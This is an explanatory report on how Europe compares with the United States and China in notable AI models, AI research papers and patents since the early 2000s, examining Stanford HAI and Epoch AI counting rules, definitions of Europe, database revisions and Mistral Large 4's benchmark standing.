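# Europe's position in AI models, research publications and patents compared with the United States and China since the early 2000s

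## What is being counted, and which countries count as Europe?

Comparisons of Europe with the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) usually count three things: the important AI models each builds, the research papers each publishes and the patents each obtains. A common source for all three counts is the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 40 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2024, 15 by institutions in China and 3 by institutions in Europe.

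Europe looks much better in papers than in models, and worse still in patents:

| Measure | Year | United States | China | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable AI models | 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of the world's AI papers | 2023 | 9.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Share of the world's AI patent grants | 2023 | 14.2% | 69.7% | 2.8% |

"Europe" in this table means the continent as the United Nations lists it, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Russia. The newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), follows the same rules and counts 50 models for the United States, 30 for China and 2 for Europe in 2025.

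Europe publishes more AI papers than the United States but builds only a small fraction as many models. Some of this contrast comes from the way people count. Counts of models, publications and patents measure different things and use different rules to decide which country gets the credit. Sources also differ in which countries they include in "Europe".

### The three measures and their sources

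A model, such as GPT-4, is a finished program whose developers have set its internal values by training it on data. A paper records research, whether or not anyone builds something with it. A patent records a legal claim to an invention that its owner may never use.

Academic institutions publish most AI papers, but companies make most notable models. According to Stanford HAI, universities and other academic institutions accounted for 84.9% of AI papers in 2023, and companies for 7.1%. Of the 61 notable models Stanford HAI had on record for 2024, companies alone made 55, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made none. A region with many good universities and few large AI companies would therefore score well on papers and badly on models.

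The counts also differ greatly in size. Stanford HAI worked with 61 models, compared with roughly 242,000 papers and 122,500 patents. When Europe's model total is three, one more release raises it by a third, whereas no single laboratory could change Europe's share of papers by that much.

The model figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a public database with several overlapping subsets. "Notable" models are those that Epoch AI judges important for their performance, citations, cost, use or historical role. "Frontier" models were among the top ten by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) when they came out. "Large-scale" models took at least 10^23 operations to train. In one version of the database, Epoch AI had recorded a reason for notability for 1,128 of the 3,731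 models. Its staff find models by following the news, releases from leading laboratories and the results of benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), so the database is a selection rather than a complete count. Epoch AI considers its coverage best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, which affects any trend that starts in the early 2000s.

To count AI papers, Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million research publications. It takes the English-language items that OpenAlex files under computer science and uses an automatic classifier to pick out those about AI from their titles and abstracts. This misses AI research filed under biology or the social sciences. It also leaves out everything in Chinese, French or German, which probably understates China's output more than Europe's.

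Other databases define "AI" differently, which can change the count greatly. Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, used its Dimensions database to count 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024 (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 for the same year. The two teams counted different sets of papers, so neither number is wrong, but shares from the two sources do not belong on the same trend line.

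Stanford HAI takes its patent data from PATSTAT, a worldwide database that the European Patent Office maintains. Stanford HAI counts only granted patents, not applications, and groups filings that protect the same invention in different countries into one patent family, so an invention with patents in Germany, Japan and the United States counts once. It identifies AI patents by searching titles and abstracts for AI terms and by using the technical codes that patent offices assign.

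### How a model, paper or patent gets a nationality

Models and papers count towards the countries of the institutions where their authors work, regardless of the authors' citizenship or who owns the institution. A paper by a German researcher at a Californian university counts towards the American total. A model from an American-owned laboratory in Paris counts towards the French total, provided that its authors give the Paris address.

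That proviso can lower Europe's count. When authors belong to an international organisation and name no particular location, Stanford HAI's rule for models assigns them to the country where the organisation has its headquarters. An author in an American company's Zurich office who puts only the company's name on a paper would count for the United States. Epoch AI's own database records the home country of the organisation that developed the model, not of each author, and has a "multinational" label for organisations with ties to several countries.

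For papers, OpenAlex uses the affiliation an author states or, if there is none, infers it from the author's recent publications, but often it can do neither. In 2023, 20.7% of AI papers had no known country, and in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, 39.3% had none, probably because the catalogue's coverage of author details changed. Over the same period, Europe's published share fell from 15.2% to 11.1% and China's from 23.2% to 17.8%. The increase in papers with no known country could explain most of Europe's fall and all of China's. Without those papers, Europe's share is about 19.2% in 2023 and 18.2% in 2024, while China's stays at about 29.2%. This comparison assumes that papers without a country have the same mix of origins as the rest, which nobody can check from the published shares.

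Stanford HAI counts patents differently, assigning each patent family to the country or region whose office issued the earliest recorded grant, wherever the inventors work. If a German manufacturer gets its first grant from the US patent office, the invention counts as American. The figures therefore show where inventors first obtained protection, which is only a rough guide to where they did the inventing. Companies have good reason to seek protection early in large markets, so the rule may well understate Europe's contribution, though the figures alone do not show by how much.

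### Full and fractional counting

Many papers have authors in more than one country, and the two usual ways to divide the credit are full and fractional counting. Full counting gives one credit to every country with at least one author. Fractional counting splits a single credit among the countries in proportion to their number of authors, so a country with *k* of a paper's *n* authors gets *k*/*n*.

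If a paper has two authors in Germany and one in China, full counting gives each country one credit, so the paper counts twice in the combined total. Fractional counting gives Germany 2/3 and China 1/3, which add up to one paper. Full counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did.

Stanford HAI uses full counting for both papers and models. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), which republishes figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also uses full counting. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting and takes the European Union as its unit. Its figures therefore differ from Stanford HAI's in both counting method and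 territory, although both sets come from OpenAlex.

The choice hardly seems to affect the model count. The seven countries in Stanford HAI's chart for 2024 have 62 credits between them, for a total of 61 models, so there was very little double counting that year.

It matters more for papers, and it affects Europe in particular because Europe is a group of countries. If a researcher in Munich writes a paper with a colleague in Paris, Germany and France each get one credit. Adding up the national totals to get a European figure then counts the paper twice, whereas a paper by colleagues in Boston and San Francisco gives the United States only one credit. To avoid double counting, the analyst has to treat Europe as a single unit from the start or use fractional counting. Ellis reports that EU countries collaborate strongly with one another in AI research, so the risk is real.

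### The definitions of Europe

Three definitions are in regular use, and the AI Index alone has used all of them. They disagree about some large countries:

| Definition | United Kingdom | Switzerland | Russia | Türkiye | Cyprus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations list of Europe | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| World Bank "Europe and Central Asia" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
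| EU27 | no | no | no | no | yes |

Stanford HAI defines "Europe" using the United Nations Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use*, which lists 51 countries and areas under Europe, including Russia, Ukraine and the Isle of Man. It places Türkiye in Western Asia, along with Cyprus, which is a member of the European Union. Its European list therefore includes 26 of the 27 EU members and many countries and areas outside the EU.

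For its regional charts, Stanford HAI switches to the World Bank's "Europe and Central Asia" grouping, which adds Türkiye, the Caucasus and the Central Asian republics. In a single report, Europe's share of AI papers in 2023 is 15.2% and Europe and Central Asia's is 18.2%, based on the same papers in the same database. A reader who took one figure from each chart could report a three-point change that never happened. For patents, the share is 2.8% under both groupings.

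The EU27 is the 27 current member states, without the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Norway. It is the natural unit for judging EU policy, since the EU has no say over Russian or (since Brexit) British institutions. The 2024 edition of the AI Index used the European Union in its headline comparison. Stanford HAI's *Inside New AI Index* (2024), a summary of that edition, reports 61 significant models from the United States in 2023, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. A year later the headline compared the United States and China with "Europe", so the 21 and the later 3 cover different territories. The switch cannot explain the fall, because the United Nations list includes every EU member except Cyprus, along with countries outside the EU, and a wider territory should have more models.

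The effect of including the United Kingdom in Europe's total varies by year. Stanford HAI counted two notable European models for 2025, one from France and one from the United Kingdom, so leaving out the United Kingdom halves the total. For 2024, leaving it out changes nothing, because all three European models were French. In its work on papers, Digital Science reports the EU27 and the United Kingdom separately, so readers can choose whether to combine them.

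### Why papers and patents arrive late

The table at the start of this section covers models from 2024 but papers and patents from 2023, because some kinds of record take longer than others to reach a database.

Counts of recent papers are incomplete because journals and conferences take time to publish them, and catalogues then take time to record their titles, abstracts and author affiliations. Stanford HAI found that capturing a year's papers in full can take until the middle of the following year, so the 2025 edition of its report stopped at 2023 and the 2026 edition stops at 2024. Our World in Data is slower, and its series still ended in 2023 after an update in October 2025. Hung extends the OpenAlex figures to 2025, but the last year of such a series is the most likely to change as late records are added.

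Patent figures are delayed by the database and, for much longer, by the patent offices. An office normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months after the first filing, and examiners may then take years to decide on it. Stanford HAI counts patents by the year they are granted, so an invention enters the figures only at the end of that process. Many of the patents in the 2023 total must protect inventions made before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

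Models are recorded faster than publications or patents. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases to its database within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and it also adds models to past years. Stanford HAI's figures of 40, 15 and 3 are based on the database as it stood on 17 March 2025, less than three months after the end of the year they cover.

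## How many notable AI models has Europe produced?

Europe (here the EU27 and the United Kingdom) produced 25 notable AI models in 2023, three in 2024 and two in 2025, according to figures Stanford HAI published a few months after each year ended. The table adds 2022 and lists the EU27 and the United Kingdom separately.

| Year of release | United States | China | EU27 | United Kingdom | EU27 and UK together |
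| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The four rows come, in order, from the 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*. The EU27 figure for 2022 is the joint EU27 and UK total of 12 minus the UK's eight, because Stanford HAI published only those two numbers. No other European country had a notable model in 2024 or 2025, so using the United Nations' longer list of European countries would not change the totals for those years. It would add one Russian model in 2022.

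The rows are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI keeps adding models to past years and the 2022 row uses a different rule for assigning countries. For example, Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, even though American output appears to rise from 40 to 50 in the last two rows. Stanford HAI made that comparison after Epoch AI had raised its world total for 2024 from 61 to about 98.

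### The models of 2024 and 2025

Outside the United States and China, Stanford HAI lists seven models for 2024: three from France and one each from Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, made three notable models in 2024, as many as the American company Anthropic, so it almost certainly accounts for the whole European total. Its models included Mistral Large 2, a language model that anyone may download for research and other non-commercial purposes. Germany fell from five models in 2023 to none in 2024, and the United Kingdom fell from four to none, though the British figure may partly reflect how the count treats Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory.

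*AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), opens by saying that the United States has produced 40 AI foundation models, China 15 and all of Europe three. A foundation model is a very large model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. The figures are easy to misread because not every notable model is a foundation model and the figures cover a single year. Totals for foundation models are much higher. Stanford HAI counted 149 for 2023 alone, of which 109 were American, 20 Chinese and 15 from the EU27 and the United Kingdom.

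For 2025, Stanford HAI counts five notable models from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, besides the American and Chinese ones. It does not name the French or the British model. Its ranking of twenty organisations includes some with only one model but none from Europe, so Mistral AI can have had at most one notable model in 2025. The British model could be from Google DeepMind, which Stanford HAI counts under Google. LG AI Research in South Korea had four models, twice as many as all of Europe, and OpenAI had 19.

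### The fall from 25 to three

The 2023 figures in Stanford HAI's summary match the full report, which also gives figures for individual European countries. France produced eight notable models, Germany five and the United Kingdom four. The other EU27 countries produced eight between them. None of them made Stanford HAI's top ten, where the lowest entry was Egypt with two, so at least four of them must have produced a model. Notable work was spread fairly widely across the EU in 2023, but a year later it came from one city.

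In shares of the world total, the change looks like this:

| Year | World total | United States | China | EU27 and UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 89 | 69% | 17% | 28% |
| 2024 | 61 | 66% | 25% | 5% |
| 2025 | 95 | 53% | 32% | 2% |

The shares for 2023 add up to more than 100% because Stanford HAI uses full counting. The American share fell as well, and China gained throughout.

Stanford HAI could not say exactly why fewer models appeared worldwide in 2024. It suggested that training runs had become larger, the technology more complex and new approaches harder to find. It also warned that Epoch AI may overlook models from countries that get less coverage. None of this obviously explains why Europe's count fell by almost nine-tenths while the American count fell by about a third and the Chinese count did not fall. Late recording is not a good explanation either, because Stanford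 HAI counted each year's models within a few months of the year's end. Epoch AI's staff may have become stricter about what they consider notable, which would most affect regions with many borderline models.

Europe had 15 foundation models in 2023, of which the United Kingdom had eight, Finland and Germany two each, and France, Spain and Sweden one each. The EU27 therefore had seven, compared with 21 notable models that year, which suggests that most of its notable models were smaller or more specialised. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different databases, and the foundation-model count assigns researchers to the country where their employer has its headquarters, so work by Meta's Paris laboratory would count as American. But if the comparison is even roughly right, much of the EU's output in 2023 could easily drop off a list increasingly filled with large companies'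 general-purpose models.

### The series since 2003

Stanford HAI's charts show how many notable AI models Europe produced each year back to 2003, but each edition gives Europe's exact total only for the latest year. For years before 2022, the only exact figures it publishes are world totals and rankings of organisations, which give a rough picture of Europe's position.

Until 2014, universities released more notable models than companies, and Europe had strong university groups. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues, working in Lugano and Munich, published connectionist temporal classification, a way of training neural networks to recognise speech without first marking where each sound begins. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford built VGG, which became a standard network for recognising images. Both have well over 1,000 citations, which is one of the ways a model can qualify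 as notable under Epoch AI's criteria. But even then Europe was not ahead of the United States. Stanford HAI found that the United States had produced more significant systems since 2002 than either China or the EU and the United Kingdom.

Companies took the lead after 2014, as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) spread through the field. The world total rose from 33 notable models in 2014 to 68 in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. The shift to companies did not hurt Europe immediately, partly because DeepMind, one of the leading company laboratories, was in London. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2019 the EU27 and the United Kingdom together still produced more notable models than China.

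Oxford is the only European institution among the twenty organisations with the most notable models from 2014 to 2025. It comes twelfth, with 17:

| Organisation | Notable models, 2014–25 |
| --- | --- |
| Google (including DeepMind) | 191 |
| Meta | 86 |
| OpenAI | 59 |
| Stanford University | 26 |
| Tsinghua University | 26 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 25 |
| University of Oxford | 17 |

The world produced about 800 notable models in those twelve years, so Google contributed to almost a quarter of them and Oxford to about 2%. Ten of the twenty organisations are companies, none of them European.

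Large language models and image generators came to dominate the field after 2020, and the world total rose from 50 in 2020 to 119 in 2023. The United Kingdom was still a major producer at the start of this period. Stanford HAI counted eight British systems for 2022, second to the United States with 16. Germany had two, France had one, and Sweden apparently had one too. That year's significant systems had 139 authors at British institutions, compared with 285 at American ones, 49 at Chinese ones and only 16 in the EU27. British institutions also supplied 22% of authors for large language and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, while German institutions supplied 3%.

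Much of the British work came from DeepMind, whose models in these years included the language models Gopher and Chinchilla, and AlphaCode, which writes programs. Stanford HAI counted 21 foundation models from the United Kingdom between 2019 and 2023 and 15 from DeepMind, so the laboratory probably accounts for most of the national total. China had 30 over the same period and the United States had 182.

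Europe's best-known model was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that grew out of research at LMU Munich. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, also had strong European roots, since its developers trained it on a French public supercomputer near Paris. But more than 1,000 researchers from many countries took part, and Stanford HAI listed the model's nationality as indeterminate.

The Chinese figure of three for 2022 is probably too low. A year after publishing it, Stanford HAI wrote that in 2023 the EU and the United Kingdom together produced more notable models than China for the first time since 2019. This contradicts a European lead of 12 to three in 2022, so Stanford HAI must have revised its figures by then. On the revised figures, China matched or exceeded Europe's output from 2020 to 2022, and Europe's lead in 2023 was an exception.

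Europe trains more large models than the recent totals of two and three suggest. Epoch AI keeps a separate count of large-scale models, whether or not they are notable, and has recorded 45 from the EU and 42 from the United Kingdom since 2020. More than half of the world's large-scale models are American and a quarter are Chinese. A model can be large enough for this count without setting a benchmark record or reaching a million users, and many European models evidently did neither.

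### From universities to companies

Companies have gone from making a minority of notable models before 2014 to making 91.6% of them in 2025. The editions for the last three years give these figures:

| Year | Companies | Companies and universities jointly | Universities | Other | Companies' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 51 | 21 | 15 | 2 | 57% |
| 2024 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 90.2% |
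| 2025 | 87 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 91.6% |

Epoch AI treats a model as joint work between companies and universities only if each side supplies at least 30% of its authors. A company model with two or three university authors on a long list still counts as a company model, so universities take part in somewhat more models than the table shows.

Stanford HAI's explanation is that leading models now need more data, computing power and money than universities have. It estimated that training cost about $600,000 for Stable Diffusion and $2.1 million for Chinchilla in 2022, and $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A university group with a business partner might be able to raise $600,000, but probably not $191 million.

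The definition of "notable" also favours companies in recent years. A model can qualify for Epoch AI's list by costing more than $1 million to develop or by having more than a million monthly users. A large company's model can meet the cost test on the day of release and the user test soon afterwards, whereas an academic paper may need years to collect enough citations. Stanford HAI therefore warns against concluding from the count of zero university models in 2024 that universities built nothing important that year. Some academic models from 2024 will probably join the list later, and some of those may be European.

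This shift hurt Europe more than the United States because European AI research relies less on companies. In 2023, companies produced 9.6% of Europe's AI papers and 16.5% of American ones, while academic institutions produced 79.5% of Europe's. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of notable models that universities made alone or jointly with companies fell from 36 to five, and the EU27's total fell from 21 to three. The timing fits this explanation, but Stanford HAI does not break its regional counts down by sector, so its figures don't show how much the two falls overlap.

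China is the main difficulty for this explanation. Its research is even more academic than Europe's, with academic institutions producing 84.5% of its AI papers and companies 8.0%. Yet its count of notable models held steady in 2024 and was twice as high in the edition for 2025. The difference is that China also had companies able to build large models when universities no longer could. Stanford HAI counted 11 notable models from Alibaba in 2025 and four from DeepSeek.

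Such companies can also keep universities involved in developing models. Tsinghua University in Beijing helped develop four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois three, but universities produced only one that year without substantial outside help. The EU27 had few such companies besides Mistral AI, and no European university appears in the 2025 ranking.

The British figures need a different explanation. Universities made only three of the world's significant systems in 2022, when the United Kingdom had eight, so most of the British ones must have involved a company or some other partner. The British count then fell from eight to four and then to none, before rising to one, although a shift towards companies should have helped a country with one of the world's leading company laboratories. Either London's laboratories were doing less notable work, or their work was no longer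 being counted as British.

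## Would different counting rules change Europe's place in models?

Other reasonable counting rules could move Europe from fourth place to third in notable AI models for 2025, ahead of South Korea but still behind China and the United States. Counting rules matter more for trends, because some widely cited year-to-year changes, including a supposed doubling of China's output, come from comparing different versions of Epoch AI's database. "Europe" here means the countries the United Nations lists as European, unless the text says EU27.

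### The nationality of Google DeepMind

The low British totals for 2024 and 2025 are puzzling, because Google DeepMind kept releasing models. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations but gives no country for any of them.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the original 2026 AI Index, credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and the United Kingdom with one, so at least 11 of Google's models did not count as British.

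Epoch AI's list of large-scale models suggests the opposite. In 2024 the list had 81 models, six of them British. In a later version, *Large-Scale AI Models*, which had at least 221 models, the British total was still six and the EU27's was 14. The British total has since reached 42 and the EU27's 45. New British models alone can hardly explain a sevenfold rise, because the British total had not changed while the list almost tripled. Epoch AI probably began to count Google DeepMind's models as British, or as both British and American.

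Whatever the label is, Europe would still be behind China in 2024 and 2025 even if every Google model counted as European. That assumption is far too generous to Europe, because Google also has large research teams in California. In 2025, Europe would have at most 2 + 12 = 14 models, compared with 30 for China. For 2024, Stanford HAI lists six Google models in its text and seven in its chart. Using the higher figure, Europe would have at most 3 + 7 = 10, compared with 15 for China. Without the Google models, the United States would have 38 in 2025 and 33 in 2024, still ahead of China.

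The gap with South Korea is much smaller. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, so Europe would overtake it if four more of Google's models counted as European.

### The criteria for a notable model

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria as they stood in June 2026. A model is notable if it meets any one of them:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
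- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- a similar level of historical significance
- a decision by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as those that meet the other criteria

The cost rule favours rich developers, and the 1% clause favours them more as spending rises, because the biggest spenders set the threshold for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, cost about $1.1 million to train, just above the fixed threshold. Stanford HAI estimates that Gemini Ultra, from the same year, cost $191 million, and 1% of that is $1.9 million. A new model that cost as much as Llama 2-70B would therefore fail the test, though this comparison is approximate because the two estimates use different methods. A model that cost $1 billion to train would raise the threshold to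 $10 million.

Llama 2-70B qualifies anyway because it has nearly 17,000 citations. A little-known European model of the same size would have to meet a different criterion to be included.

A model can qualify for Epoch AI's list without being expensive. A small, specialised model can qualify by being the best at a narrow task, provided Epoch AI recognises the benchmark. It does so if the benchmark has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch AI's staff can also add a model that is unusually cheap for its performance, even if others perform better. University groups and small companies can meet these tests, so the cost rule is unlikely to be the main reason why Europe has so few models on the list. Epoch AI also has cost estimates for only 225 of its 3,731 models, which limits how often it can apply the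 rule precisely.

Academic models used to qualify more easily. Under the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI's documentation in early 2024, a model needed only 1,000 citations, and there was no cost rule. Epoch AI's main page for the database still lists 1,000 citations, so it's unclear when the stricter rule took effect or how consistently staff apply it.

Going back to a threshold of 1,000 citations would probably add few European models for 2024 or 2025, since recent papers have had little time to collect even that many. The change would matter more for the 2010s, when universities built a larger share of notable models.

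### Revisions to past years

Stanford HAI takes its figures from a snapshot, a copy of Epoch AI's database made on one day. The world totals for past years changed a good deal between the snapshots for the 2025 and 2026 editions:

| Year of release | Snapshot of 17 March 2025 | Snapshot of 12 February 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
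| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |

The total for 2024 rose by 61%, probably because Epoch AI kept finding models from that year. The falls are harder to explain. They are consistent with a higher citation threshold, which would remove moderately cited models from the late 2010s, but Epoch AI may also have reviewed old entries for other reasons.

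Because of these revisions, the rise from 40 to 50 American models is not evidence of growth, and neither is China's rise from 15 to 30. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China's count doubled, but the 15 comes from the 2025 snapshot and the 30 from the 2026 one. If Stanford HAI is right that releases fell in every major region in the 2026 snapshot, China must have had at least 31 notable models in 2024 and the United States at least 51.

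Stanford HAI does not publish the revised 2024 count for each region, but these minimums limit how many models Europe could have had. Subtracting 51 and 31 from the world total of 98 leaves 16 models for everyone else. Four models in the first count came from other countries outside Europe. If those four are still on the list, Europe had at most about 12. The limit could be slightly higher, because a model with authors in both Europe and the United States counts for both.

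Europe's total for 2024 may therefore be well above three, and the fall from 25 in 2023 less steep than it looked. The total probably still fell. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition used one snapshot for both years and found fewer releases in 2024 from both the EU and the United Kingdom.

Stanford HAI's rankings of organisations hint at who gained from the revisions. Subtracting each organisation's 2025 models from its 2014–25 total gives a revised total for 2014–24, which can be compared with the figure in the previous edition. On this comparison, Nvidia gained ten models and OpenAI four, while Google lost about eight. The University of Oxford gained at most one. Mistral AI is not among the top twenty organisations, where the lowest total is ten, so it has at most ten notable models across all years. These figures do not suggest that the first count missed a large group of European models, although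 smaller organisations do not appear in the rankings.

### The revised 2026 edition

Press reports that give 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025 are also correct, but they use a later version of the same publication. Stanford HAI reissued its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) with figures from a snapshot of 22 April 2026. The table also shows what would happen if Europe received credit for every Google model:

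| Count for 2025 | United States | China | South Korea | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original edition | 50 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Revised edition | 59 | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| Revised edition, all Google models also credited to Europe | 59 | 35 | 8 | at most 16 |

The countries in Stanford HAI's chart had a combined 89 credits in the original edition and 107 in the revised one, while the number of models worldwide rose only from 95 to 102. Some of the increase in credits therefore probably came from assigning countries to models that were already on the list. Europe gained nothing from the added models or the new country assignments, so its total of two does not look like the result of unfinished data entry.

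The revised edition still includes the statement that releases fell in all major regions. That can hardly be true of the new figures, since the world total for 2025 is now 102 and the 2024 total is still 98. Stanford HAI probably carried the sentence over from the original edition.

Comparing counts made soon after each year ended also does not show whether the world's output of notable models rose or fell in 2025. Epoch AI had found 61 models from 2024 about eleven weeks after that year ended, and 95 from 2025 only six weeks after that year ended. Developers may have released more notable models in 2025, or Epoch AI may have found them sooner.

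### Counting large models instead

Epoch AI's list of large-scale models provides another test of Europe's position. It uses a fixed threshold for training compute, so nobody has to judge whether a model is important. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which republishes the list, training on that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

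The European Policy Innovation Council's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) reports that the EU27 had 0.06 large-scale models per million people in 2025, about 9% of the US figure of 0.65. The EU27 ranked sixth of the seven economies compared, which also included China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Those rates work out at roughly 27 models for the EU27, which has about 450 million people, and 220 for the United States, which has about 340 million. These are probably cumulative totals, because Epoch AI has recorded only 521 models from all years that reached or may have reached the threshold. The EU27 figure is lower than the 45 that Epoch AI gives. The difference may come from models with developers in several countries, since Our World in Data puts some models under a separate "multinational" heading. The only EU countries it lists are Finland, France and Germany.

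An elevenfold gap per person is large, but much smaller than the gap in notable models for 2025, when the original edition's count was one for the EU27 and 50 for the United States. The large-scale count helps Europe because it covers several years, including those before Europe's recent decline, and because its threshold has stayed the same while leading models have grown. Llama 2-70B used about eight times the threshold amount of training compute in 2023, so a developer can appear on the list without being close to the leaders.

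The count is also less exact than a fixed threshold makes it seem. Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute, and it says its "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 30. Models near the threshold can therefore easily end up on the wrong side of it. Epoch AI may also miss models that developers keep secret. If most of those are American, the EU27's true level is below 9%, a figure EPIC describes as a maximum.

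Europe looks worse when models are weighted by training compute. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the writer Dror Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of each year's notable models, dividing multinational models among the countries involved. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute in recent models. The data are incomplete, since Epoch AI has compute figures for only 38% of the models in its database, but the result shows that Europe's low total is not just due to counting small and large models equally.

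### Gaps in the database

As of June 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Epoch took the early ones mainly from textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically. Because the database goes back to 1950, the early models average fewer than four a year. Two or three missing European models could therefore change a region's rank for any given year, so any claim that one region led in 2003 or 2007, including the United States, is weak.

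Coverage of the next period is better but uneven. For 2010 to 2018, the database has 131 language models and 152 vision models, compared with 1,801 and 536 since then. Epoch AI thinks its coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably worse, even for recent years, so a European company that makes speech models is more likely to be missing from the database than one that makes chatbots.

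Stanford HAI's warning about countries that get little publicity may apply to some smaller European countries, especially where developers announce models only in the national language. Epoch AI made a particular effort to search Chinese sources for its large-scale list, and it may not have looked as hard for models announced in Polish or Greek. But a very large number of models would have to be missing to change Europe's position relative to China. Europe would need 33 more notable models to match China's revised total for 2025. Even if all 14 Google models in that edition counted as European, Epoch AI would still have to have missed another 19.

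## How far behind are Europe's best models?

Europe's best language model, Mistral Large 4, came out in October 2026, roughly seven to eleven months after American developers had reached its level and about four months after Chinese developers had. These estimates depend on two benchmark indexes and several assumptions, and the American lead could be as short as five months or as long as 14. They also count Google DeepMind as American. Mistral AI is French, so its results apply to both the EU27 and wider Europe.

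### Mistral Large 4 on a benchmark index

Mistral released a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and made its weights, the trained parameters, available for anyone to download on 29 October. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and picks a few at a time. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always active.

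Independent tests ranked Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open-weight models from four Chinese developers, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). At the launch, Mistral had described the model as competitive with the strongest open-weight models in the world.

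Those tests came from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. One coding benchmark tests whether a model can make changes to real software that the people who maintain it would accept. A science benchmark consists of research-level physics problems.

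The table gives scores on version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. The Mistral scores, from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, use a minor update of the same version.

| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | United States | 50 |
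| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral AI | France | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral AI | France | 4 |

Large 4's score is less than half the leader's. It is six points behind the best Chinese models then available to download and 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released.

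Mistral Large 4 is not especially cheap to use either. When the preview came out, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs its biggest flaw. The final version cut the average cost of an index task from $4.21 to $2.06, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task and scores 55. An organisation that runs Large 4 on its own computers would have different costs, and may care more about keeping its data in-house than about cost.

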